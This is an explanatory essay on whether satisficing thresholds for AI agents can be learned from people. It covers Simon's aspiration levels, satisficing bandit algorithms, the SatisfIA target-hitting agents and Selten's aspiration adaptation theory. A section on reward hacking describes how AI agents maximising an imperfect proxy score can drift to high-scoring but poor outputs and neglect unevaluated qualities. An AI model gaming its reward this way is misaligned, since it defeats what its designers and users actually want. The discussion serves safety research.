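# Can satisficing thresholds be learned from people instead of set by designers?

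## What a satisficing rule contains and which parts could be learned

Satisficing means choosing the first option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. An option is good enough if it meets a threshold, which psychologists call the aspiration level. The economist Herbert Simon introduced the idea in the mid-1950s, beginning with *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), as an alternative to the "economic man" of standard theory, who knows every option, can work out every consequence and always picks the best one. Simon saw no evidence that people do this computation when they face complicated choices. His Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), describes a simpler procedure in which people form an aspiration about how good an option they should find, search until something meets it, and then stop.

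Simon's definition doesn't specify where the threshold should come from. Checking that a plan's pay-off exceeds a given amount is much easier than showing that no other plan has a higher pay-off, and Simon thought the easier check might be enough for all practical purposes, "provided the minimum required pay-off can be set 'reasonably'". A person looking for a flat or a job sets the threshold from experience. For an artificial agent, a designer can set it, or the agent can learn it from people's behaviour, from their ratings or from its own results. How hard it is to learn depends on which part of the rule the agent has to learn.

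### The four parts

A satisficing rule specifies which quantity to judge, what threshold to compare it with, how to adjust the threshold after success or failure, and what to do once an option has passed. An agent could learn any one of these while a designer fixes the rest.

The quantity judged is sometimes obvious, such as the price of a house, but often it is several things at once. Simon's example is comparing jobs on salary, climate, pleasantness of work and prestige. These have no common unit, but a satisficing rule can handle them by setting a minimum for each. People can also disagree about the quantity while agreeing about the aim. In a field study in Milwaukee in 1934–5, Simon found two officials quarrelling over playground money. The public works administrator saw a playground as a green oasis in a crowded city, while the recreation administrator saw it as a place where children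 played with adult guidance. Learning the quantity means using people's choices or judgements to find out which features of an outcome they look at. Otherwise the designer picks a score that the system can measure and hopes that it represents what people care about.

The threshold is the line between satisfactory and unsatisfactory. Simon's house seller regards 15,000 dollars as acceptable and anything less as unsatisfactory. This rule treats offers of 16,000 and 25,000 dollars alike, even though the second is better. Simon defended this in two ways. Offers may arrive one at a time, each needing an answer before the next comes in, so the seller never chooses between the two. And if extra money matters less and less as the price goes up, a two-valued scale may be a decent approximation to the seller's real preferences. Learning the threshold means estimating this number instead of having a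 designer set it as a constant.

The adjustment rule moves the threshold. In Simon's version, the aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find, so a few options tend to remain acceptable. He called this a "vague principle" and noted that it could be formalised in many ways. For example, upward and downward moves might differ in size, or a persistent chooser might respond to failure by considering more options before lowering the threshold. To learn the adjustment rule, an agent would have to infer how large the steps are and what triggers them. A designer could instead write an update formula. Without one, the threshold stays fixed. The adjustment rule is easy to overlook because a single decision doesn't reveal it. But if people's thresholds move, a threshold estimated from last month's choices describes only that month.

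In the house sale, the seller takes the offer and the matter is over, but what an agent does once satisfied is less obvious in other cases. A chess player who finds a forced mate generally plays it without checking whether another move also mates, and if several moves would do, the threshold doesn't determine which one the player picks. Simon admitted that he had no theory of the order in which people examine alternatives. An artificial agent that has reached its threshold might halt, choose at random among the acceptable options, turn to another task, or use its spare effort to push the score higher still. In the last case, despite having a threshold, it behaves like a maximiser, an agent that picks whatever has the highest expected value of its objective. Learning this part of the rule would mean copying what people do after they have enough. Otherwise, the designer has to specify it explicitly.

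### A threshold that can be computed

In some problems, nobody needs to learn the threshold from people because it follows from the facts of the situation. In *Modeling Agents through Bounded Rationality Theories*, Rosenfeld and Kraus set computer science students one such problem as a programming task. A buyer wants a television, and prices across shops follow a normal distribution with mean 1000 and standard deviation 200. The buyer can find out a shop's price only by going there, and each visit costs 15, for instance in lost wages. Returning to a shop costs nothing extra. The buyer wants to minimise the price paid plus the total cost of the visits.

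Suppose the best price so far is x. Another visit turns up a price p. If p is below x the buyer saves x − p, and if not the buyer saves nothing. The expected saving from one more visit is therefore the average of x − p over all prices below x, weighted by how likely each price is. The buyer should stop when that expected saving has shrunk to the cost of the visit:

$$\int_0^x (x-p)\,\frac{1}{200\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{p-1000}{200}\right)^2}dp = 15$$

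With a price of 900 in hand, the left-hand side is about 40, so another visit is worth making. With 700 in hand, it is about 6, so the buyer should stop. The two sides are equal at x = 789. About 14.6 per cent of shops charge less than that, and their average price is about 686, so another visit offers a 14.6 per cent chance of saving an average of 103, which is worth 15.

The buyer needs to look only one visit ahead, however many shops remain, because the best price in hand can only fall as the search goes on. The expected saving from another visit can therefore only shrink, while the visit still costs 15, so if the next visit isn't worth making, no later one will be. Rosenfeld and Kraus take this result from the economist Martin Weitzman's 1979 work on search. The stopping price, known as a reservation price, also equals the expected total cost of following the rule when there is no shortage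 of shops. On average, the buyer makes just under seven visits, costing about 103, and pays about 686 for the television, for a total of 789. Simon derived the matching property for his house seller, whose lowest price worth accepting today equals what the seller can expect to get by refusing and carrying on.

From outside, this buyer looks like a satisficer, since the buyer takes the first price at or below a fixed number. But the buyer found that number by optimising, which required knowing the mean, spread and shape of the price distribution and the cost of a visit. Simon observed that a house seller would need "virtually complete information" about future offers to do the same. Without it, his seller starts with a high acceptance price, watches what offers come in, and gradually moves the price down or up until an offer clears it. The seller never calculates a probability. The equivalent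 television buyer might begin by hoping for 600, a price that only about one shop in forty-four will beat, and raise the limit after a few disappointments. Where that buyer ends up depends on the starting limit, the size of the increases and the luck of the first few shops.

The economist George Stigler later built a theory of search in which the chooser equates the cost of searching with its marginal return, as the 789 buyer does. Simon objected that people would have to estimate the costs and returns of search in a situation already too complicated for them. He allowed that a threshold that keeps adapting might, in the long run, come to match the optimal one with search costs included, but he didn't prove it.

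An agent that can estimate the price distribution and the cost of a visit can compute the threshold of 789 without seeing a human shopper. Simon's kind of threshold comes from a particular person's history and habits, so an agent must either get it from that person or build up a history of its own.

### Why anyone wants a threshold in an AI system

Much of the interest comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Its policy maps situations to actions, and training changes the policy to increase the total reward it can expect. For a television-buying agent, the situation is the best price so far, the actions are "buy" and "visit another shop", and the reward is minus the money spent. A demonstration is a record of a person, or another policy, doing the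 task, such as a list of the shops one buyer visited and the price at which they stopped. An agent can use demonstrations to copy the actions or to infer what the demonstrator was trying to achieve. When nobody can write down the reward for a task, such as giving a helpful answer, developers often train a reward model on human judgements and use its scores as the reward.

Standard reinforcement learning tries to maximise reward, which causes problems when the reward is an imperfect proxy for what people want, as it usually is. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how this tends to go wrong. Early in training, a high proxy score goes with real quality. Strong optimisation then drives the policy towards kinds of output that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where the score depends on superficial features. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning*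 (2026) cites experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in which optimising against an imperfect reward model eventually lowered performance as judged by a stronger one. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates the mechanism with a small numerical example. A generator produces one of three outputs. The score is 60 per cent true acceptability and 40 per cent a spurious feature that is strong in the rare output.

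| Output | How often the generator produces it | True acceptability | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The score is usually informative, since A beats B in both columns. But a maximiser picks C, the worst of the three, and gets an acceptability of 0.4, while the untrained generator averages 0.74. A satisficer that draws outputs from the generator and accepts the first one scoring at least 0.6 nearly always ends up with A, and averages 0.88. If its threshold is raised to 0.63, only C passes, and the satisficer does exactly as badly as the maximiser. The benefit of a threshold therefore depends on its value and on whether that value stays fixed.

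Three illustrative outputs can't show how general the problem is. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, prove a broader version by adapting an economic model of employees who neglect whatever the boss can't measure. Their agent divides a fixed amount of effort among several qualities, only some of which are evaluated, and gives extra weight to those. It therefore puts less effort into each unevaluated quality than the designer would want (under standard conditions on how effort turns into quality), and the true value of the result falls short of the best achievable. The proof assumes the agent behaves as if it were maximising. A threshold would limit how far such an agent pursues the evaluated qualities at the expense of the others, but it wouldn't by itself give the agent any reason to attend to the others.

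Maximising a proxy is not always harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguished a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising the proxy is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it does damage. Which form applies depends on how common extreme errors in the proxy are. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the earlier assumption that the error is independent of the goal. They found that if goal and error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error, selecting ever higher proxy scores keeps raising the goal. For example, if the error is independent of the goal and the goal has four times its variance, each extra point of proxy raises the goal by about 0.8 points on average. A satisficer gives up value in this case and gets nothing in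 return. They also constructed a case in which very large errors are not especially rare (the errors are heavy-tailed) and tend to occur when the goal is low. In that case, pushing the proxy up drives the expected goal down to its minimum.

The stakes also depend on how capable the agent is. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study an agent that knows its environment and maximises a fixed proxy defined over outcomes. Under their conditions, the agent does worse than one acting in ignorance unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. A companion result, which they call "Goldilocks' Law", shows that even with very little information, some proxy optimised to some limited degree beats the ignorant baseline. Their main theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are unrelated, and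 the extension that relaxes this lets the agent generalise only within clusters of outcomes. They limit optimisation by penalising departures from a set of baseline policies, not by setting an aspiration level. Goldilocks' Law also shows only that a right amount of optimisation exists, and doesn't provide a way to find it.

### Why not set the number by hand

It may be impossible to know in advance the point at which optimisation turns harmful. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that whether and when this happens depends on the gap between the proxy and the true goal, and that nobody can measure this gap because nobody can write down the true goal. They conclude that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimisation. They also regard the strong, damaging form of Goodhart's law as the plausible default, but this is more speculative because it is a judgement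 about the same gap they say nobody can measure. If they are right that the breaking point is hidden, a designer who sets a threshold is guessing whether it falls above or below that point.

Another difficulty is that scores often have no natural unit. A reward model trained on comparisons needs only to score the better answer higher than the worse one. Adding 100 to every score leaves the ranking unchanged, but every answer may then pass a threshold of 50 that used to be demanding.

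Tasks also change. If the spread of television prices halves from 200 to 100, the best stopping price rises from 789 to about 933. A buyer who still holds out for 789 will visit about 57 shops on average and spend more on the visits than on the television.

People differ in what they should accept and in what they mean by acceptable. Someone whose time is worth twice as much, so that each visit costs 30, should stop at about 866 in the original problem. Softer qualities may have no agreed scale; Maier and colleagues note that individuals and cultures interpret even truthfulness differently. The number of thresholds can also become unmanageable if each quality needs its own minimum, as in Simon's job example. Wang and Huang assume that every pair of interacting tools adds at least one new quality to check, such as whether the output of one is suitable input for the other. Under that assumption,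 ten tools that all interact would add at least 45 qualities, since they form 45 pairs.

"Learning the threshold" can mean three different things. An agent might infer a number, for example that this shopper buys at 789 or below. It might infer the adjustment rule, for example that this shopper starts out hoping to pay 600 and accepts paying 20 more after every disappointing shop. Or it might train on thousands of recorded shopping trips until it buys roughly when people would have bought, without inferring either the number or the rule. An inferred number becomes outdated when prices change. An inferred adjustment rule can respond to the new prices, provided that people in the new market revise their hopes as they did in the old one. An agent that imitates the recorded trips may do well as long as the shops resemble those in the recordings, but it has no explicit threshold that a designer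 could inspect or keep fixed.

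## How agents use a given threshold and what a wrong one costs

An agent needs an algorithm to turn its threshold into choices. The simplest setting for studying such algorithms is the bandit problem, in which an agent chooses repeatedly from the same set of options. Each choice yields a random reward, and the agent learns about an option's rewards only by trying it. If every reward is either 0 or 1, an option with an average reward of 0.7 yields 1 on 70 per cent of trials. Performance is usually measured by regret, the total reward the agent loses by not always choosing the best option.

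A maximiser can never stop exploring, because an option that has done badly so far may just have been unlucky. If the agent starts with no knowledge of the pay-offs, its regret must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of trials. A threshold can remove the need to keep exploring, but only if it is set at the right level.

### The Risk-sensitive Satisficing rule

Tamatsukuri and Takahashi (2018), in *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret*, analyse a rule known as Risk-sensitive Satisficing. On every trial, the agent picks the option with the largest value of

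$$n(r-S)$$

where n is the number of times it has tried the option, r is the option's average reward so far and S is the threshold.

Since n times r is the total reward an option has given, the formula amounts to a running score for each option. Each trial of an option subtracts S from its score and adds the reward received, and the agent always plays the option with the highest score. If an option's true average reward is p, its score changes by p − S per trial on average, while the scores of the other options stay the same.

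Multiplying by n makes the agent cautious when it is satisfied and adventurous when it isn't. If several options have averages above S, a well-tried one tends to have the largest balance, so the agent sticks with what it knows. If every average is below S, each trial has made an option's balance more negative, so the agent turns to options it has hardly tried. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi, 2026) explains this by rewriting the rule. The agent behaves as if each option's value were a weighted average of r and S, where the weight on r is the option's share of all trials so far. An untried option is therefore valued at exactly S, and the estimate for an abandoned option drifts back towards S even though the agent keeps all its data.

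Tamatsukuri and Takahashi prove that if at least one option has a reward above the threshold S, the agent eventually chooses only such options. If S lies strictly between the rewards of the best and second-best options, only the best one qualifies, and regret stays below a fixed ceiling however long the agent runs. S can change over time, provided that it stays in this range or enters it after a finite time. They acknowledge that the proof relies on some approximations, but regret stayed below the ceiling in their simulations.

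This is consistent with the logarithmic minimum for maximisers, because S gives the agent information about the pay-offs. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi concede that having such a threshold is a kind of "cheating". But an agent can still use the information badly. In simulations with 100 options, they gave the same midpoint threshold to a cruder satisficer, which picks at random until some option's average exceeds S. Its regret rose rapidly, while the Risk-sensitive Satisficing agent converged on the best option faster than the standard maximising algorithms in the comparison.

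### Two options, several thresholds

Suppose two options give average rewards of 0.5 and 0.7. With S = 0.6, the better option's balance grows by an average of 0.1 per trial and the worse option's shrinks by the same amount. If the agent starts on the worse option, that option's balance eventually falls below the other's and the agent switches. An unlucky streak on the better option may send the agent back for a while, but eventually the better option's balance stays higher permanently.

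With S = 0.4, both balances grow. Suppose the agent tries the worse option first and gets a reward. That option's balance is then 0.6, while the untried option's is 0. The agent keeps choosing the worse option, whose balance rises by 0.1 per trial on average and may never fall back to 0. In roughly one run in four, the agent stays on the worse option permanently, losing 0.2 per trial.

With S = 0.9, both balances shrink, the worse option's by 0.4 per trial and the better option's by 0.2. The agent keeps switching to whichever option has the higher balance, so it never settles on one, and the two balances fall together. It therefore tries the better option twice as often and averages two-thirds of 0.7 plus one-third of 0.5, or about 0.63.

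| Threshold | Average change in balance per trial, worse option | Average change in balance per trial, better option | Outcome | Regret after 10,000 trials |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | +0.1 | +0.3 | Settles on either option | Close to 0, or about 2,000 |
| 0.6 | −0.1 | +0.1 | Settles on the better option | At most about 5 |
| 0.71 | −0.21 | −0.01 | Never settles | About 100 |
| 0.9 | −0.4 | −0.2 | Never settles | About 670 |

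A small error in the threshold S does much less harm than a large one. When no option can reach S, the agent tries each option in inverse proportion to its shortfall, S − p. With S at 0.71, it still picks the better option about 95 per cent of the time in the long run. As S rises further, the shortfalls become proportionally more alike and the choices approach a coin toss. When S is too low, fewer runs get stuck on the worse option as S gets closer to 0.5.

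Even inside the gap, settling takes longer if S is close to one of the pay-offs. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi's ceiling on regret is about 5 for S = 0.6 and about 125 for S = 0.68, although actual losses are usually far smaller. So in this problem, a learned threshold can be off by almost 0.1 in either direction before the guarantee disappears. But if the pay-offs were 0.69 and 0.7, an error of 0.01 could be enough to lose it.

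Shinriki and colleagues tested the case where no option can reach the threshold S, using eight options with randomly drawn pay-offs. Regret rose linearly when S was fixed at 1.0 and rose less when the agent lowered S in response to the evidence.

### SAT-UCB, which falls back on maximising

Whether S = 0.4 was a mistake depends on why somebody chose it. If 0.4 is enough, an agent that stays on the 0.5 option has done its job. *Regret Bounds for Satisficing in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (Michel, Hajiabolhassan and Ortner, 2023) therefore uses a different measure, satisficing regret, which counts only how far the chosen options fall short of S and gives no credit for exceeding it. In the example, satisficing regret is zero for S = 0.4 whichever option the agent picks.

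Their algorithm, SAT-UCB, tries every option once and then applies the following steps on each trial:

1. If any option's average reward is at least S, choose one of those options.
2. Otherwise, give each option an optimistic estimate, which is its average reward plus a margin for uncertainty. If any optimistic estimate reaches S, choose at random among the options whose estimates do.
3. If none does, choose the option with the highest optimistic estimate.

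The margin at trial t is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\log(1+t\log^2 t)}{n}}$$

so it shrinks as the agent tries the option more often. The third step is what UCB1, a standard maximising algorithm, does all the time.

Michel and colleagues prove that if some option yields more than S, satisficing regret stays below a constant. If no option does, ordinary regret grows only logarithmically, as it does for UCB1. With S = 0.9 in the two-option example, SAT-UCB would explore until both optimistic estimates fell below 0.9, then increasingly choose the 0.7 option. The Risk-sensitive Satisficing agent would still give a third of its trials to the other option.

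In their experiments with 20 options, UCB1 kept trying unsatisfactory options, while SAT-UCB soon stuck to a satisfactory one. When they set the threshold out of reach, SAT-UCB usually did slightly worse than UCB1 because of the random exploration in step 2. A variant without that step, SAT-UCB+, did better in practice, but they couldn't prove a constant bound for it. Shinriki and colleagues later found that Risk-sensitive Satisficing had lower regret than SAT-UCB+ when S was at the midpoint. A designer therefore has some reason to prefer Risk-sensitive Satisficing if they trust the threshold, and SAT-UCB if they suspect it's too high.

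All of this assumes that the reward measures what people want. If it's an imperfect proxy, an agent that falls back on maximisation does what the threshold was meant to prevent. Of the earlier outputs A, B and C, for example, C has the highest score but the lowest true acceptability. If these are the three options and the threshold is an unreachable 0.7, SAT-UCB ends up concentrating on C and gets an acceptability of about 0.4. Risk-sensitive Satisficing splits its trials in inverse proportion to the shortfalls, choosing C about 49 per cent of the time, A 37 per cent and B 13 per cent, for an average acceptability of about 0.61. Its regret, measured by score, is much higher than SAT-UCB's, even though its choices are more acceptable on average. But the untrained generator does better still, at 0.74, so an agent's failure to settle on one option is not much of a safeguard.

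### When the threshold is close to what is possible

Even a reachable threshold can require many trials. SAT-UCB's guarantee gets weaker as the unsatisfactory options get closer to the threshold S, because the agent needs more trials to tell that they fall short. If the options are prices that can take any value, some may be just below S, and the guarantee becomes useless.

*Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits* (Feng, Ma and Zhu, 2024) avoids this problem with an algorithm called SELECT. It runs an ordinary maximising algorithm for a while, picks one of the options tried at random, and tests it repeatedly. It then keeps playing that option until a pessimistic estimate of its pay-off falls below S, and then starts a new round. If a satisfactory option exists, SELECT's satisficing regret stays constant. The constant depends on how far the best option exceeds S, not on how close the unsatisfactory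 options are to S.

Feng and colleagues also show that no algorithm can avoid some dependence of this kind. With a fixed number of options, the satisficing regret that any algorithm must risk in the worst case is inversely proportional to the margin between S and the best pay-off. If a designer raises S from 0.5 to 0.6 when the best pay-off is 0.7, the margin halves and this unavoidable regret doubles. *Understanding the Gaps in Satisficing Bandits* (2026) likewise proves that learning is harder when options are close to the threshold, even if they are easy to tell apart from one another. An agent could therefore be slow to satisfy a threshold learned from an expert whose results are already close to the best possible.

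### Longer tasks

In a bandit problem, one choice doesn't affect the next. In most tasks it does, so an agent needs to know how much to demand at each step in order to get enough overall. Tsuboya, Kono and Takahashi (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Focus on Adjusting Policies to Reach Targets*, extend Risk-sensitive Satisficing to such tasks with a method called RS². The designer sets a single target for the total reward, and the agent derives a threshold for each situation from it:

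$$S(\text{situation}) = \beta \times \text{target} + (1-\beta)\times \text{highest estimated action value}$$

Here β measures how far recent results have fallen short of the target. If the target is 195 and the agent has recently averaged 97.5, β is 0.5. If the agent meets or exceeds the target, β is 0.

In CartPole, a simulated task, a cart has to keep a pole upright for up to 200 steps and earns one point per step. With a target of 195, RS² learned the task faster than a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm and a version of that algorithm with a bonus for novelty. However, the formula limits how much the agent explores, not how much reward it seeks. Once β reaches 0, the threshold in each situation equals the value of the action that looks best, so only that action meets it. An agent that has achieved its target therefore keeps favouring the action it expects to score highest.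 This is harmless when the score is the number of steps a pole stays up, but it gives little protection against a faulty proxy.

### SatisfIA: hitting a target exactly

Jobst Heitzig and colleagues designed their agents to avoid this. Their project, SatisfIA, is motivated by the worry that it may be impossible to write down an objective that is safe to maximise. An ordinary satisficer with a target of at least 20 can still choose the policy that maximises the total. The basic SatisfIA agent instead tries to make the expected total equal to its target, called its "aspiration". If the aspiration is 20, an expected total of 200 is as much a failure as one of 2.

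In one of the project's examples, a household robot shops for apples. It can walk to the market, take a bus that arrives in time on two days out of three, or stay at home. At the market it can buy three apples or six. The robot first uses a model of these facts to calculate the lowest and highest average number of apples it could get after each action. The range is 3 to 6 for walking and 2 to 4 for the bus, and staying at home always yields 0.

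Suppose the target is 3.5 apples and the robot takes the bus. The target is three-quarters of the way up the bus's range, and the robot keeps the target at that relative position in the next range. If it reaches the market, where the range is 3 to 6, the new target is 5.25. It meets this target on average by buying six apples with probability 3/4 and three with probability 1/4. If the bus is late, the only possible total is 0, so that becomes the target. The average over both cases is two-thirds of 5.25, or 3.5.

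Sometimes an action's range doesn't contain the target. If the target is 2.5, the robot might consider walking, whose nearest possible value is 3, and staying at home, which gives 0. It then walks with probability 5/6 and stays at home with probability 1/6.

Heitzig and colleagues prove that this procedure always works when the model is correct and the original target is feasible, meaning it lies between the lowest and highest expected totals available at the start. The proof works backwards from the end of the task. Each end of an action's range is the average of the corresponding ends of the ranges that may follow it, plus any immediate gains. So if the agent keeps the same relative position in every range, the new targets average out to the old one. No policy can hit a target outside the feasible range. Replacing an overambitious target with the nearest feasible one, which is the maximum,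 would turn the agent into a maximiser.

The guarantee covers only the average. The robot with a target of 3.5 never brings home 3.5 apples, and on a third of its bus trips it brings home none. An agent could also meet any feasible target on average by tossing a weighted coin once and then either maximising or minimising throughout. If its task were to restore the average global temperature to its pre-industrial level, it would be gambling between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. Carrying the target forward step by step makes such extremes less likely but doesn't exclude them. In the example with a target of 2.5, a robot that walks to the market has a new target of 3, the bottom of the range, so it behaves as a minimiser from then on. Usually many actions are compatible with the target, so the project lets the agent choose among them by separate safety criteria, such as how much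 an action would change the environment.

Heitzig and colleagues later extended the method to several criteria at once, which brings it closer to Simon's job example. The user specifies a region of acceptable combinations, for example at least two apples and one pear at no more than one euro per item. The region must be convex, meaning any average of two acceptable combinations is also acceptable. The agent approximates the set of feasible combinations with simplices (triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts) and passes the region forward from step to step, as the robot does with its single number. The amount of computation grows linearly with the number of possible transitions and only polynomially with the number of criteria.

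### Learning to hit the target

These guarantees assume that the agent already has a good model of the world. The SatisfIA team originally tried to do without one by adapting Q-learning, in which an agent learns from experience an estimate, Q, of the total future reward that follows each action in each situation. A normal Q-learning agent takes the action with the highest Q.

In the simplest adaptation, the agent aimed at every step for a Q-value a fixed fraction of the way from the lowest to the highest. A fraction of 1 gives a maximiser and 0 gives a minimiser. In bandit tasks, the total reward rose linearly with the fraction, so a designer could choose the fraction that gave the desired total. When actions affected later situations, this relation no longer held. In one small example, the expected total was 20 times the square of the fraction, so a fraction of one half gave an expected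 total of 5 out of a possible 20. A designer who doesn't know this curve in advance can't tell which fraction will give enough reward.

The team therefore gave the agent an explicit target and had it carry the target forward. The agent could do this by subtracting each reward from the target as it arrived, or by rescaling the target by relative position, as the shopping robot does. Subtraction can leave the agent with an impossible target. Suppose an agent with a target of 10 is equally likely to receive 15 or 1 first. After receiving 15, it needs −5 more, which may not be available. After receiving 1, it can collect the missing 9. Without the −5, its average total is 12.5, which is above the target. Rescaling avoids this problem in theory.

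In practice, subtraction worked better than rescaling. Rescaling requires Q and the two ends of the range to be numerically accurate, whereas an ordinary maximiser only needs to rank the best action first. Early in training the estimates of Q were too low, so even modest targets seemed high and the agent began its episodes by maximising. An agent that subtracts rewards can detect that it has overshot and stop collecting, but an agent that rescales can't correct itself this way.

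Results were promising in bandit tasks and disappointing in harder ones, such as small grid worlds where the agent had to race a boat or find an exit. A later version, which learned the upper and lower estimates separately, did about as well with rescaling as with subtraction in the boat race after a million training steps, but still did poorly in the exit task. The team concluded that the learning algorithms were more at fault than the idea of a target, and switched to planning with a given model. That diagnosis is plausible given how much rescaling improved with better estimates, but the team hasn't shown that a learning agent can hit its targets reliably in complex environments. The experiments do show that wrong estimates can make an agent with the right threshold behave as if its threshold were wrong.

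### Where the number comes from

None of these agents learns from people what counts as enough. In the Risk-sensitive Satisficing experiments, the researchers compute the midpoint from the true pay-offs, which the agent can't see. SAT-UCB and SELECT take the threshold S as an input. Feng and colleagues have in mind targets that organisations set in advance, such as a cloud service answering 99 per cent of requests quickly enough or a shop avoiding running out of stock 90 to 95 per cent of the time. Tsuboya and colleagues took their threshold of 195 from the official definition of success at CartPole. In the apple example, the household eats 21 apples a week and wants five in reserve, so it sets the target at 26 minus the number it has left.

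SatisfIA goes further by making the separation a design principle. Its working assumption is that designers should hard-code the procedure for choosing actions rather than let it emerge from training. Such an agent could still learn a target from people, but designers would fix how it acts on that target.

Any of these algorithms could use a threshold learned from people in place of S. Whether it would work depends on the agent's options as well as on the people. Shoppers or workers who are used to options with rewards of 0.85 and 0.95 might reasonably hold out for 0.9. An agent that copied their threshold but had to choose between options with rewards of 0.5 and 0.7 would never settle on either.

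## How people form and revise aspiration levels

A person who held out for 0.9 and kept getting 0.5 or 0.7 would probably lower their aspiration level after a while. Psychologists studied this adjustment before Simon made it part of his theory, and economists and management researchers have since tried to write down the rule behind it.

### The level-of-aspiration experiments

In 1944, the psychologists Kurt Lewin, Tamara Dembo, Leon Festinger and Pauline Sears reviewed the early research in the chapter *Level of Aspiration*. In a typical experiment, a person repeated a scored task, such as throwing at a target, and announced before each attempt the score they would try for. The experimenters could then measure how far the new goal lay above the last result (the goal discrepancy) and how far the next result lay above or below that goal (the attainment discrepancy). Someone who scores 6 and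 then aims for 8 has a goal discrepancy of 2. If they then score 5, the attainment discrepancy is −3.

According to the theory of aspiration levels, as van Baal (2026) summarises it in *The Consumer's Reservation Price as an Adaptive Aspiration Level*, people judge their performance against their aspiration. A score of 5 is therefore a failure for someone aiming higher, but it would please someone aiming for 4. A result they judge a success raises their next goal, and one they judge a failure lowers it. The first goal in a series is often vague. It can depend on experience with similar tasks, beliefs about what is possible, news of how others have done, and the person's character and culture.

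Later research has confirmed that people generally raise their goals after success and lower them after failure. Vogt, Rohmann and colleagues (2026), in *Revising Career Goals on LinkedIn*, cite a meta-analysis that found this pattern overall, but it found only 37 studies between 1940 and 2022 that explicitly measured how people revise their goals. Most came from educational psychology and used university students, so the evidence is consistent but covers a narrow range of people and tasks.

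The best predictor of how much people revise a goal is how far they were from it. Vogt and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.51 between the two, so the gap accounts for about a quarter of the variation in revisions. An agent that used only the gap could usually predict whether a person would raise or lower a goal, but would often be wrong about how much.

### Selten's theory of several goals at once

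A target-throwing score is a single number, whereas Simon's job seeker had to set minimum levels for salary, climate and several other things. The economist Reinhard Selten developed a theory of how people adjust several aspirations together. He and Heinz Sauermann published it in German in 1962, and Selten (1996) restated it more formally in *Aspiration Adaptation Theory*.

Selten wanted an alternative to the standard view that people maximise expected utility, which requires consistent judgements of value and probability. In his 2011 lecture *Reaching Good Decisions without Utility and Probability Judgements*, he pointed out that even checking a large set of such judgements for consistency is NP-complete, and concluded that it is beyond human beings.

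The decision maker in his theory has several goal variables, such as a firm's profit and its market share, and no rate for trading one against another. Each goal has a scale of separate levels, and the aspiration level is a list with one level for each goal. The decision maker doesn't know in advance which lists are feasible but can check any particular one, much as a director can ask a department whether it could meet a sales target.

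An urgency order determines which goal the decision maker tries to raise first. A "retreat variable" is the goal that the decision maker lowers when the whole list turns out to be infeasible. The procedure usually starts from the previous period's list and runs as follows:

1. If the list is infeasible, lower the retreat variable by one step. Repeat until the list is feasible.
2. Try to raise the most urgent goal by one step. If that is infeasible, try the next most urgent goal instead.
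3. After each successful step up, go back to step 2.
4. When no single step up is feasible, stop and carry out the plan that goes with the list.

Suppose a bakery owner cares about monthly profit, measured in steps of 10,000 euros, and market share, measured in steps of 5 percentage points. The table gives the highest feasible profit at each market share, first in normal times and then after a rival has opened nearby. The owner can't see the table and learns what is feasible only by testing particular combinations of profit and market share.

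| Market share | Highest feasible profit, normal times | Highest feasible profit, with a rival |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| 10% | 40,000 | 30,000 |
| 15% | 40,000 | 20,000 |
| 20% | 30,000 | 10,000 |
| 25% | 10,000 | Not feasible |

In normal times, the owner starts with goals of 20,000 euros in profit and a 10 per cent market share, and treats profit as more urgent. The owner raises the profit goal to 30,000 and then 40,000 euros, but 50,000 is infeasible. The owner then raises the market share goal to 15 per cent, which is feasible. Neither goal can now go higher, so the owner stops at 40,000 euros and 15 per cent. If market share had been more urgent, the same procedure would have ended at 30,000 euros and 20 per cent.

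Then the rival opens, and a profit of 40,000 euros with a 15 per cent market share is no longer feasible. Suppose market share is the retreat variable. The owner lowers it to 10 per cent, but the combination is still not feasible, so the owner lowers it to 5 per cent, which works. The owner can then raise the profit goal to 50,000 euros, and stops there.

If the rival later closes, the owner keeps the aspiration of 50,000 euros and 5 per cent instead of returning to the old one, because no single step up from it is feasible even in normal times. The owner has then held two different sets of thresholds under identical market conditions, without any change in priorities. An observer who recorded only the thresholds and the market conditions might conclude that the owner was inconsistent, even though the owner followed one rule throughout.

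Unlike an agent in Simon's simplest version of satisficing, the bakery owner finds at the outset that 20,000 euros and 10 per cent are feasible, but keeps asking for more until something prevents a further increase. The owner still isn't a maximiser, because the owner never compares 40,000 euros and 15 per cent with 30,000 euros and 20 per cent. But an agent that copied this adjustment rule would raise its threshold whenever it found that it could. Designers who want a threshold to limit optimisation may not want to copy that part of human behaviour.

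### Running a simulated monopoly

For decades, the theory had little experimental support, partly because testing it requires a situation in which people state their goals. Selten, Pittnauer and Hohnisch (2012), in *Dealing with Dynamic Decision Problems when Knowledge of the Environment Is Limited*, created one by asking 63 participants to run a computer-simulated monopoly for 50 periods. They had to maximise long-term profit, but knew only whether each variable raised or lowered others and where there were delays.

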